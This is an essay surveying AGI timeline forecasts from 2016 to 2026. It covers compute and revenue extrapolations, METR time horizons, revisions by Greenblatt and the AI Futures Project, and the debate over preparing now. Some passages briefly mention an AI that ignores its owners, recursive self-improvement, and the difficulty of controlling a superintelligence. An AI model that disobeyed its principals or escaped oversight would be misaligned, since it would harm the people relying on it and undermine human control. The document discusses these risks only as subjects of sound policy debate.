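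To turn a count of missing breakthroughs into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly breakthroughs come. If each has the same chance of arriving at any time and takes five years on average, the median wait for AGI is about three and a half years if it needs one breakthrough. If it needs two, the wait is about six years when researchers can look for both at once, and more than eight when they can't start on the second until they have the first. The made-up five-year average affects these results more than any other number. Sutskever has ideas he considers promising, but he has not published them, so outsiders can't judge how far along they are. He also runs a company that was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion to pursue a different approach from its rivals. This financial interest is a reason to discount his view of current methods, just as critics discount early dates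 from companies that sell AI built with those methods.

Since early 2025, AI time horizons on software tasks have grown from about an hour to more than 16 hours, so AI can do work that takes a person two full days despite the missing abilities. But METR's tasks are a poor test of Patel's argument because they require little background knowledge. Being unable to learn on the job hardly affects an agent's performance on such tasks, but it would hurt performance considerably six months into a job as a video editor.

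### The wrong method

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a more fundamental objection to language models. He estimated that in the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, the eyes have sent the brain about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models contains. Most of what the child knows about the world comes from this kind of input. LeCun therefore wanted systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of their actions, and use those predictions to plan. In October 2024 he said that getting all of this to work would take years, if not a decade.

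LeCun had also applied the arithmetic of compounding errors to every word a language model writes. If each word has some small chance of taking the answer off course, a long enough answer is almost certain to go wrong. This holds only if the model can't recover from its errors. Models trained to reason, such as o3, have since weakened the argument because they write long chains of thought and often detect when a line of reasoning isn't working. In his June essay, Patel, who was sceptical about much else, described them "correcting" themselves.

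Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks intelligence comes from acting in the world and learning from the results. In Sutton's view, a language model learns to imitate what people write and has no goal by which to measure its success. Patel put a version of this to Karpathy, asking why AI shouldn't learn as an animal does, by making sense of the world without millions of years' worth of text. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because most of that ability comes from evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a model on the internet, which Karpathy called "crappy evolution", and build on the result. Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way of learning, not a store of facts. Karpathy partly agreed, and suspected that models might do better if they remembered less.

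Many researchers shared the doubts about current methods. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question did not mention a date, although people have often cited the 76% figure as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who expected a new method in 2027 and AGI in 2029 would have answered "unlikely", as would someone who expected AGI in 2100 or never. Sutskever, whose range began in 2030, would presumably have been among the 76%. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. The training behind o3 was new in 2024, and a respondent could treat it as either a further step in scaling or one of the new ideas that scaling needed.

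By late 2026, critics of language models had been wrong about how far existing methods would go on some tasks, but perhaps right about others. METR published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have no automatic way to score whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

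### Compute, data and the range of human skills

Ege Erdil gave the most detailed argument for a late date in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil's median for fully automating remote work was about 20 years away, around 2045, with a 30% chance within ten years. Even this was about half the median of 40 years that Erdil gave for a similar milestone in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo.

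Erdil began by asking which trend to extrapolate. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so he used the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. Scaling this up to the world and allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs gives about $20 trillion.
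2. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Getting from there to $20 trillion takes a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings.
3. At one doubling a year, AI would reach that level in seven to eight years.

Erdil expected AI revenue growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thought the growth rate of AI revenue would most plausibly fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate falls by a fraction s each time, each doubling takes r = 1/(1 − s) times as long as the one before. Together, n doublings take (r^n − 1)/(r − 1) years.

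| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% (the same dollar increase every year) | 199 |

This is simpler than Erdil's own projection, but it tests one of his claims. He wrote that the exact 30% figure was not essential, because any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades. Here a 10% slowdown leads to 11 years. The threshold is also open to question, since it assumes AI will cost as much as the workers it replaces. If AI could do their work for a fifth of the price, about 5.3 doublings would be enough, instead of 7.6.

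Erdil expected AI to be expensive because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. Evolution has had a very long time to improve how people see, move and deal with one another, but almost none to improve their arithmetic. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. AI's advantage should keep shrinking as it takes on more of what people are good at.

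He therefore assumed that AI would need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaced. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, which equals four million brains if a brain does 10^15. With prices falling at their usual rate and $10 trillion of spending a year, in 20 years chips would provide about ten times the computation of all human brains. But most people don't do remote work. If only a tenth do, AI would need 3.3 fewer doublings of computing power to match their brains.

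The *AI 2027* scenario avoids this long wait by having AI automate its own research first. Erdil doubted that AI could do this. A researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so he didn't expect it to be much easier to automate than other remote work. Extra researchers, human or artificial, also need computing power for experiments, and many improvements to AI software work only at large scale. He called these arguments "not very strong". He gave a 10% chance that a tenfold acceleration would occur within the decade and last at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

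Erdil's expectation of steady progress until AI had automated much of the economy now looks doubtful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the increase to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling is also much less than the tenfold acceleration Erdil thought unlikely, and it doesn't show what would happen if the supply of computing power stopped growing. The weak results on designing tests support his point that research involves more than code.

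### Judgement from experience

Patel asked Karpathy why he predicted a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy replied that he had about 15 years' experience watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He said the remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult, and added, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

Karpathy had made the kind of mistake he was warning about. At OpenAI in the 2010s, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project failed because language models could not yet give an agent any understanding of what was on the page. He described two or three occasions on which researchers had tried to build complete agents before the necessary parts existed. His experience makes him well placed to notice when a system shown in a demonstration still needs years of work.

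Choosing between ten years and twenty is much harder. People develop reliable intuitions by making many similar judgements and soon finding out whether they were right, and forecasters of AGI don't get that practice. Karpathy's examples were also mostly forecasts that were too optimistic. A researcher who remembered competition mathematics or simple Python code, where AI reached the forecast milestones years early, might have given a shorter forecast. Asking several experienced people helps only if their experience differs, and many of them worked in the same few laboratories.

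Recent experience can mislead even careful forecasters over short periods. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, and Cotra already thought the January forecast was much too conservative. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months of the interview. Both cases suggest that a forecast like "a decade" needs a wide margin in both directions, though neither settles when AGI will arrive.

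### From reasons to dates

To arrive at a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much work is left and how fast people are doing it. Erdil estimated both, so readers can see that his date moves from the 2040s to the mid-2030s if growth slows less than he expected. The march of nines also produces a date once someone decides how many nines a job requires, but Karpathy did not make that calculation and based his ten-year forecast on intuition.

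The arguments about continual learning and generalisation contain no estimate of the rate of progress. They make AGI in the next year or two less likely, because finding a new method, testing it and building it into large models usually takes time. Patel noted that o1 came out nearly two years after GPT-4, although the idea behind it looked simple in hindsight. But a laboratory may already have done some of this work, so AGI in the next few years is still possible. Patel called superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". The objections from LeCun and Sutton, like the AAAI survey, rule out even fewer dates. If they are right, larger versions of current models will not be enough to produce AGI, but it remains unclear when a different method might succeed.

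Even Erdil gives a 30% chance of arrival within ten years, which is almost exactly what a constant yearly chance with a 20-year median would give.

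## Late 2025: ten years becomes the cautious answer

By the end of 2025, a forecast of ten or twenty years, which had counted as short in 2016, counted as long, and some commentators treated it as bad news for AI companies. Forecasters pushed their dates back in the second half of 2025, but mostly by one to two and a half years, which is small compared with the change in tone.

### How the sceptics reached the old short forecast

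Toner (2025) had pointed out the change in vocabulary on April 1, in her essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. She thought the old debate between short and long timelines had made sense, because the two sides disagreed about a fact that mattered to whether preparing was worthwhile.

People with short timelines then began to talk about five years or less, while many of their opponents shortened their estimates to ten or twenty. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, repeats Toner's two examples, Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning. Both used to think that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it ever came, and both now put it at about ten years. LeCun is the weaker example, because when he said "years, if not a decade" in 2024 he was talking about getting his own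 methods to work, which sounds more like a minimum than a median.

A sceptic who now says "ten to twenty years" accepts a much higher chance than the 10% within 20 years that Holden Karnofsky argued for in 2016. If the median is 15 years and the yearly chance is constant, the chance within 20 years is 60%. Such a sceptic can still oppose early preparation, but can no longer argue that nothing suggests AI will get very advanced in the next thirty years. Marcus doesn't oppose early preparation. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blames premature warnings for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be, yet says of 10 to 20 years that "it's not a lot".

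When Toner's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that long timelines had become short only among people Toner knew in tech circles. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes". The commenter suggested that perhaps the physicists didn't know the latest AI, or people in AI didn't know the latest physics and so underestimated the job.

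One room of physicists proves little, but the AI Impacts surveys support the objection. Of the two combined dates from 2023, even the earlier one, 2047, is 22 years after Toner's essay. The later one, 2116, is for automating every occupation, and few of the respondents will live to see it. The physicists were asked about their own occupation, so 2116 is the fairer comparison, and on that question their answers were much like those of AI researchers. Toner's account fits the people who argue about AGI dates, a much smaller group than scientists or even AI researchers, but her point about what "ten to twenty years" implies applies to anyone who gives that answer.

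### GPT-5 and the "Doomer narratives"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman had said that it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject and had made him feel "useless relative to the AI". According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the release was followed by a string of bugs, and OpenAI suddenly cut off access to every older model, then quickly reversed that decision. GPT-5 got the best scores yet on standard tests, but many users felt it was a step backwards in daily use. Most of the press was soon treating the model as a sign that AI progress had stalled, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

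Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, agreed that OpenAI had oversold the release and that it improved less on the company's previous models than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. That comparison is demanding, because GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, whereas GPT-5 came only a few months after o3's public release. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* noted that GPT-5's result on METR's time-horizon graph fitted the existing exponential curve. According to Wiblin, Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also puts GPT-5 in the middle of a trend that had been rising about twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

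A better reason for doubt came in the same month, when METR found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. This weakens the link between time horizons and useful work, regardless of how OpenAI handled the launch.

On August 9, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted his argument with approval. Sacks said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics. He acknowledged strong progress, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks"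 scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race "is highly dynamic so this could change". Fortune (2025) placed him close to the middle, between the optimism of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the warnings of Dario Amodei.

Sacks had good evidence that no company was pulling far ahead in 2025. But the take-off he described was supposed to begin once AI could do most AI research, and even *AI 2027* did not forecast that before 2027. His evidence counts more against the large lead that the scenario gives its fictional company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote in December that he did not expect any real company to get so far ahead.

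Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, went further than Sacks and said that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". Amodei had forecast its arrival in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. A disappointing product in August 2025 could make those dates less likely but could not refute them. Kokotajlo called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

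### "Hype Correction"

In December, MIT Technology Review's *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025) led a package of articles about resetting expectations. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*, the others included pieces on Altman's public claims, what an AI bubble would look like, whether coding tools make developers more productive, and why a chatbot that passes the bar exam hasn't replaced lawyers. These articles mostly address how useful AI was in 2025 and who was paying for it, so even if all their answers were discouraging, they could still be weak evidence about 2035.

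The package also included interviews with 20 researchers and advocates who worry about AI. Obsolete reports that most said their timelines had become slightly longer over the past year. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, said "Thank God we have more time". Stuart Russell said, much as he had in 2016, that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Toner said that most people she knew of had once expected AGI to be many decades away and now expected it in a few years to 20 years. The interviews were about a setback to their cause, yet their forecasts would have sounded extreme nine years earlier, when Russell and Oren Etzioni were arguing in the same magazine.

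### Karpathy's decade and Altman's few thousand days

The response to Andrej Karpathy's ten-year forecast in October shows most clearly that ten years had come to count as cautious. There was talk of the AI bubble popping, and even FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had helped write the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, referred to Karpathy's "much longer timelines". It added that its own forecasters on the project had already expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

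Karpathy called himself five to ten times more pessimistic than the people he heard from at San Francisco house parties and on Twitter. If he was right, the people at those parties expected AGI in one or two years. Metaculus forecasters expected it later. Their median moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during the year, so in October it was probably between six and eight years away. Karpathy's date was only two to four years later, and he defined AGI differently.

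In September 2024, Altman had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which readers took as a bold claim. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, three thousand is late 2032, and four thousand is autumn 2035, when Karpathy's decade ends. Altman's claim was bolder because he was describing a more powerful system than Karpathy was, but he said only that it was possible in that time. A reader who wanted to know how long the world had before AI could do most office work would still have learned roughly the same thing from both men.

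Mowshowitz, commenting on the Karpathy interview, also read Altman's phrase as about ten years. He thought Altman meant there was no time to lose, while people took Karpathy's ten years to mean they had all the time in the world. People now called such timelines long instead of short, and he found it crazy that the mood could change so much when nothing had happened and the opinions were close to what everyone had been saying before.

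He was right about Karpathy, but a few forecasters had changed their numbers as well as their words.

### Greenblatt's August update

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development without people by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut these to 15% and 45%. He moved half of the ten percentage points he took from the years before 2029 to the next four years, and half to the years after that.

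AI had nonetheless progressed faster than usual in 2025. METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought there was a fair chance of much faster progress, because developers were greatly expanding the training that had produced o3. He had imagined horizons of eight hours by August. When that didn't happen, he lowered the probability of the fastest scenarios, though the year also made a sudden stop look less likely. He suspected that much of the year's gain was a one-time jump from o3.

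Greenblatt reasoned that if horizons double every 170 days, AI will reach 80% success on month-long tasks in about four years, or mid-2029. His median estimate was that automating all research engineering would take around two more years. He then allowed another three to eighteen months for the rest of AI research, such as deciding what to study. Adding these up gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits a forecast of slightly under even odds by 2033. Automating all AI research before 2029 would probably require AI to reach the month-long tasks by the start of 2028. That would need a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance.

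A reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap. According to Redwood Research, he answered that his update came mostly from the year as a whole, and that the release just prompted him to write it up. The title of his post probably made GPT-5 look more important to forecasters than it was.

### The AI Futures Project's new model

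At the end of December, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a larger revision. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the model the group had used in April. With middle settings, the old model had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder if time horizons grew at an accelerating rate, and September 2028 if they grew at a steady exponential rate. The new one gives December 2031. *AI Futures Model* breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

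| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

The largest item comes partly from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI doubled researchers' output and kept it doubled, software would improve twice as fast forever. In practice, each improvement makes the next harder to find, so a single doubling of effort brings a limited gain.

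A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose the efficiency of AI software is proportional to all the research effort that anyone has put in so far, and that it triples every year as human effort grows. If AI now doubles that effort permanently, efficiency after t years is

2 × 3^t − 1

times its present level. The old assumption gives 9^t. After three years, efficiency would be 27 times higher without AI's help, 53 times higher with it, and 729 times higher under the old assumption. In other words, AI's help puts researchers about seven months ahead of schedule, when the old model would have put them three years ahead.

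The rest of the two years came from correcting the old model, which had overestimated how much AI helps at the intermediate stages on the way to full automation. A programming bug caused about half of that error, and the choice of a more optimistic curve caused the other half.

Little of this shift came from new evidence about AI. The authors say that changes to the modelling mattered more, and they attribute only 0.6 years of delay directly to new data, because horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than they expected. That figure leaves out the strong result at 50% success from Claude Opus 4.5, a new Anthropic model. The slower growth in computing power and staff may also partly reflect recent information. Even on the most generous count, evidence from 2025 explains less than two of the five years, and the rest comes from errors that someone could have found in April.

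The forecasters' own estimates moved less than their model's. Eli Lifland had distrusted the old model's estimate of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and his own median was 2030. His new median for automated coding was mid-2032, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo reminded a reader, in a reply published below the announcement, that his median had been 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. He now expected roughly the events of the scenario, "just maybe taking a year or two longer to play out". He intuitively thought automated coding was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

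Some newspapers reported the revision as a delay from 2027 to 2034. One headline in The Guardian was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The authors' own views had shifted by perhaps one to three years. The year 2027 came from their illustrative story and was earlier than their median forecast. In the announcement, Kokotajlo gives 2034 as the date for automated coding if time horizons grow steadily instead of at an accelerating rate. He thinks steady growth is less likely, and if he also assumes the recent doubling time of about four months, it gives 2030.

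A shift of that size is also small compared with the model's uncertainty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing just the one that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The forecast also depends on the horizon at which coding counts as automated. Lifland used 125 years, but a physicist objected in the comments that ten years would already be superhuman, since few engineers spend more than ten years of their careers actually writing software. The difference is 3.6 doublings, or about two years at seven months each.

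### Evidence and relabelling

Wiblin's explanation of the longer forecasts gives more weight to what researchers learned in 2025. They had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get better at messier work, such as organising an event, but mostly they didn't. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from letting them think for longer. Developers could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough chips in the world to increase it to 100 minutes for ordinary questions. Training was also inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord estimated that this could teach a model as little as a millionth of what the older kind of training taught it with the same computation.

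These findings justified somewhat later forecasts, mainly by making very early dates less likely, as in Greenblatt's case, but they are weaker evidence about the 2030s. The price of a given ability was falling fast. One result on a reasoning test had cost $4,500 per question, and a year later OpenAI matched it for $11. Developers had also found something new to scale up each time an older method stopped yielding gains. Wiblin said this was why he wasn't very confident in his explanation. As he acknowledges in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, opinion was already swinging back by the time he published it.

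| Forecast | Early 2025 | Late 2025 or January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2031 | November 2033 |
| Lifland, superhuman or automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, AI research fully automated by 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Between 2020 and 2024, the Metaculus crowd's expected wait for general AI fell by about 45 years. During 2025 it rose from about six and a half years to just under eight, which reversed only about 3% of that fall. New evidence and corrected models can explain a rise of this size, but not why ten years went from a bold claim to a deflating one in thirteen months. That happened mostly because people had begun to compare forecasts with the "two or three years" that company leaders gave in January 2025, which makes almost any other forecast sound long.

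## Does a ten-year forecast justify preparing now?

In 2016, a ten-year forecast had been a reason to start preparing, but by the end of 2025 many listeners took it to mean that preparation could wait. Helen Toner disagreed. In a MIT Technology Review interview quoted by Obsolete, she said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, "We should have a lot of people working on this." In a newsletter about why AGI might take longer than expected, 80,000 Hours (2025) also concluded that people needed to work on the risks now, even if AGI was decades away, because the problems might take a lot of effort to solve.

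Set out step by step, the argument for preparing now has five premises:

1. Transformative AI is likely enough to arrive within about ten years that the possibility matters.
2. A great deal depends on how well people handle its arrival.
3. Useful preparations take years to work.
4. People can begin some of them before they understand the technology.
5. Starting now costs little compared with being late.

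In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply a version of this argument to governments. They assume that transformative AI within ten years is a real possibility and leave others to defend that claim. They also assume that a technology with such major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.

### How likely is likely enough

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that urgent research and precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity might not survive. Nearly every published forecast of advanced AI gives a probability above 1%. Tom Davidson's central estimate, for someone who knew little about AI beyond its past failures, was about 8% by 2036.

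A bar this low would justify preparing for many things besides AI, since people can attach a 1% chance to almost any disaster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more fundamentally in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable records or rules for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

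This argument works better against probabilities of catastrophe than against forecasts of arrival, which can at least draw on measured trends and on earlier forecasts that can now be checked. A government that declines to estimate the probability must also still decide whether to act, and doing nothing makes sense only if the probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor propose favoring policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Such policies depend less on a probability, but they still use money and staff that could go elsewhere.

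### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI will change society over decades, even if the underlying methods improve suddenly. Companies first have to turn a new method into products that work, then people and organisations have to change how they operate, and there is a limit to how fast each step can happen. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

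Some of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because simple models are easier to check. The health software company Epic sold a more complex tool for detecting sepsis, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Ordinary office use of AI was also limited. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

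Those figures date from a time when no AI model could do an hour-long software task even half the time. They show how quickly people adopted tools that needed constant supervision, and it is unclear whether AI that could learn a job by itself would spread as slowly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would start to improve itself within two to ten years and eventually become capable enough to make most of these limits irrelevant.

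In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which narrows the dispute considerably. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. They don't expect this, because they think building such a system would require long trial and error in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the essay gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

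The two sides therefore disagree much less about the stakes than about when strong AGI will arrive. That makes it hard for an undecided reader to settle on the milder view. *AI 2027* forecasts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. A reader who gives that forecast only a one-in-five chance of being right should still put the chance of strong AGI within ten years at 10% or more. Holden Karnofsky defended the same figure in 2016, but for a period twice as long.

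Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants to attack a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this would include using AI to find weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small public bodies, which have few defences.

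The best-known case against treating AI as an emergency is also a case for preparing. The disagreement is over which preparations to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly available models, so that no single company or government controls the technology. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever appeared. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on the same few systems. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend going ahead cautiously with the open approach, while staying ready to change course.

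### What a three-year delay costs

Winter and Bullock argue that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and give officials flexible legal powers. If it waits until the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response. Historical records are the best guide to how long such work takes.

Suppose a preparation takes L years and is useful only if people finish it before transformative AI arrives. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and the median is m years away, the chance of finishing in time after a delay of d years is

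2^(−(L + d)/m)

The table shows how that chance falls if people start in three years instead of now.

| Median forecast | Two-year measure | Ten-year programme | 25-year programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 63% to 31% | 10% to 5% | Under 1% either way |
| 10 years | 87% to 71% | 50% to 41% | 18% to 14% |
| 30 years | 95% to 89% | 79% to 74% | 56% to 52% |

Delay lowers the ten-year programme's chance of finishing in time by about five percentage points if the median forecast is 30 years, and by nine if it is ten. With a median of three years, the reduction is again five points, because the programme would probably have been late anyway. The reduction is greatest when the median is about eight years. Long programmes therefore lose most from delay when the forecast is close to their own length, so a ten-year forecast is a particularly bad reason to put off a ten-year programme.

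Very short forecasts shift priorities towards quick measures and slowing AI down. With a median of three years, quick measures gain the most from an immediate start, because a three-year delay halves the chance of finishing a two-year measure in time, from 63% to 31%. If a slowdown moved the median from three years to six, the ten-year programme's chance of finishing in time would rise from 10% to 31%, a much larger gain than from starting it three years earlier.

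Real forecasts have longer tails than this formula, so they give long programmes a better chance of finishing in time. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast left a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037, so someone who broadly shares it should give a ten-year programme about a one-in-four chance of finishing in time. The formula also counts unfinished work as worthless, but a government that has hired half the experts it needs is better off than one that has hired none.

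Oren Etzioni replied that clear warnings would leave ample time to act. People do respond quickly in emergencies, but they tend to respond crudely. Toby Ord expects the timing to stay uncertain until the events themselves, when only the bluntest measures will still be possible. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government may regulate harshly and badly once it is frightened, which should worry opponents of regulation as much as anyone.

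Steady exponential growth makes warnings easy to miss. Winter and Bullock point out that for more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. If AI time horizons double every four months, they will grow from one-eighth of a worrying length to the full length in a year.

### Waiting to learn more

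The economist Robin Hanson made perhaps the best case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022). He expected AI to develop as energy and transport had, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement, and abilities growing no faster than customers could use them. People would deal with most problems as they appeared. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do more damage by ignoring its owners, but people already have ways of dealing with disobedient managers and generals.

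Hanson saw little point in designing controls for systems nobody had seen. Engineers have usually learned to control a technology by studying in detail how it does particular tasks. He also observed that money invested now would pay for much more analysis later. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he allowed for exceptions, such as a problem that forces people to make an important choice unusually early, but he thought someone had to show that AI was one of them.

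The strength of the investment argument depends on the forecast. Suppose savings earn 5% a year after inflation and become useless for preparation once transformative AI arrives. A ten-year median implies a 6.7% chance of arrival each year, so waiting to spend the savings loses more in expectation than they earn. The expected loss equals the return at a median of about 14 years. Waiting therefore made financial sense for someone who expected transformative AI in the 2060s, but not for someone who accepts Andrej Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

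Hanson would probably reject the assumption that the money becomes useless. If AI arrives gradually, people can keep spending on safety, with better information each year. For him, the question therefore depended on whether AI progress would be unusually "lumpy", with one team suddenly far ahead of everyone else. The leading models of 2025 were close together, as he would have predicted. But he also assumed that AI's abilities would not grow faster than people's capacity to use them, and that could fail even if a dozen companies were level. A government that needs five years to write a rule has much the same problem whether one company or ten release a far stronger model every few months.

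Waiting also lets people learn more before they start, which the delay formula leaves out. If three years of learning cut a ten-year programme to seven, people who waited would finish at the same time as people who started at once, and would probably do better work. In the Forethought essay, Ord notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote it. Anyone who had built detailed controls around the systems of early 2017 would have had to redo much of the work. Laws can go out of date even faster. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

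This is a strong argument against early work that depends on technical details, but plenty of useful work doesn't depend on them. In the Asterisk essay, both camps support technical expertise in government, independent audits, whistleblower protections and research on making AI follow human intentions. Kapoor and Narayanan also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

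In a 2014 essay on when to do work on existential risk, Ord argued that some kinds of effort are worth more early on. These include choosing a direction, because changing course later wastes earlier work, and training people and enlarging a field, because the benefits build on one another. Some work also has to happen in order. Someone must have an idea before a researcher can test it, and students must learn a subject before they can supervise others. Hanson's savings could fund more hiring in 2035, but the people hired would still need years to become experienced.

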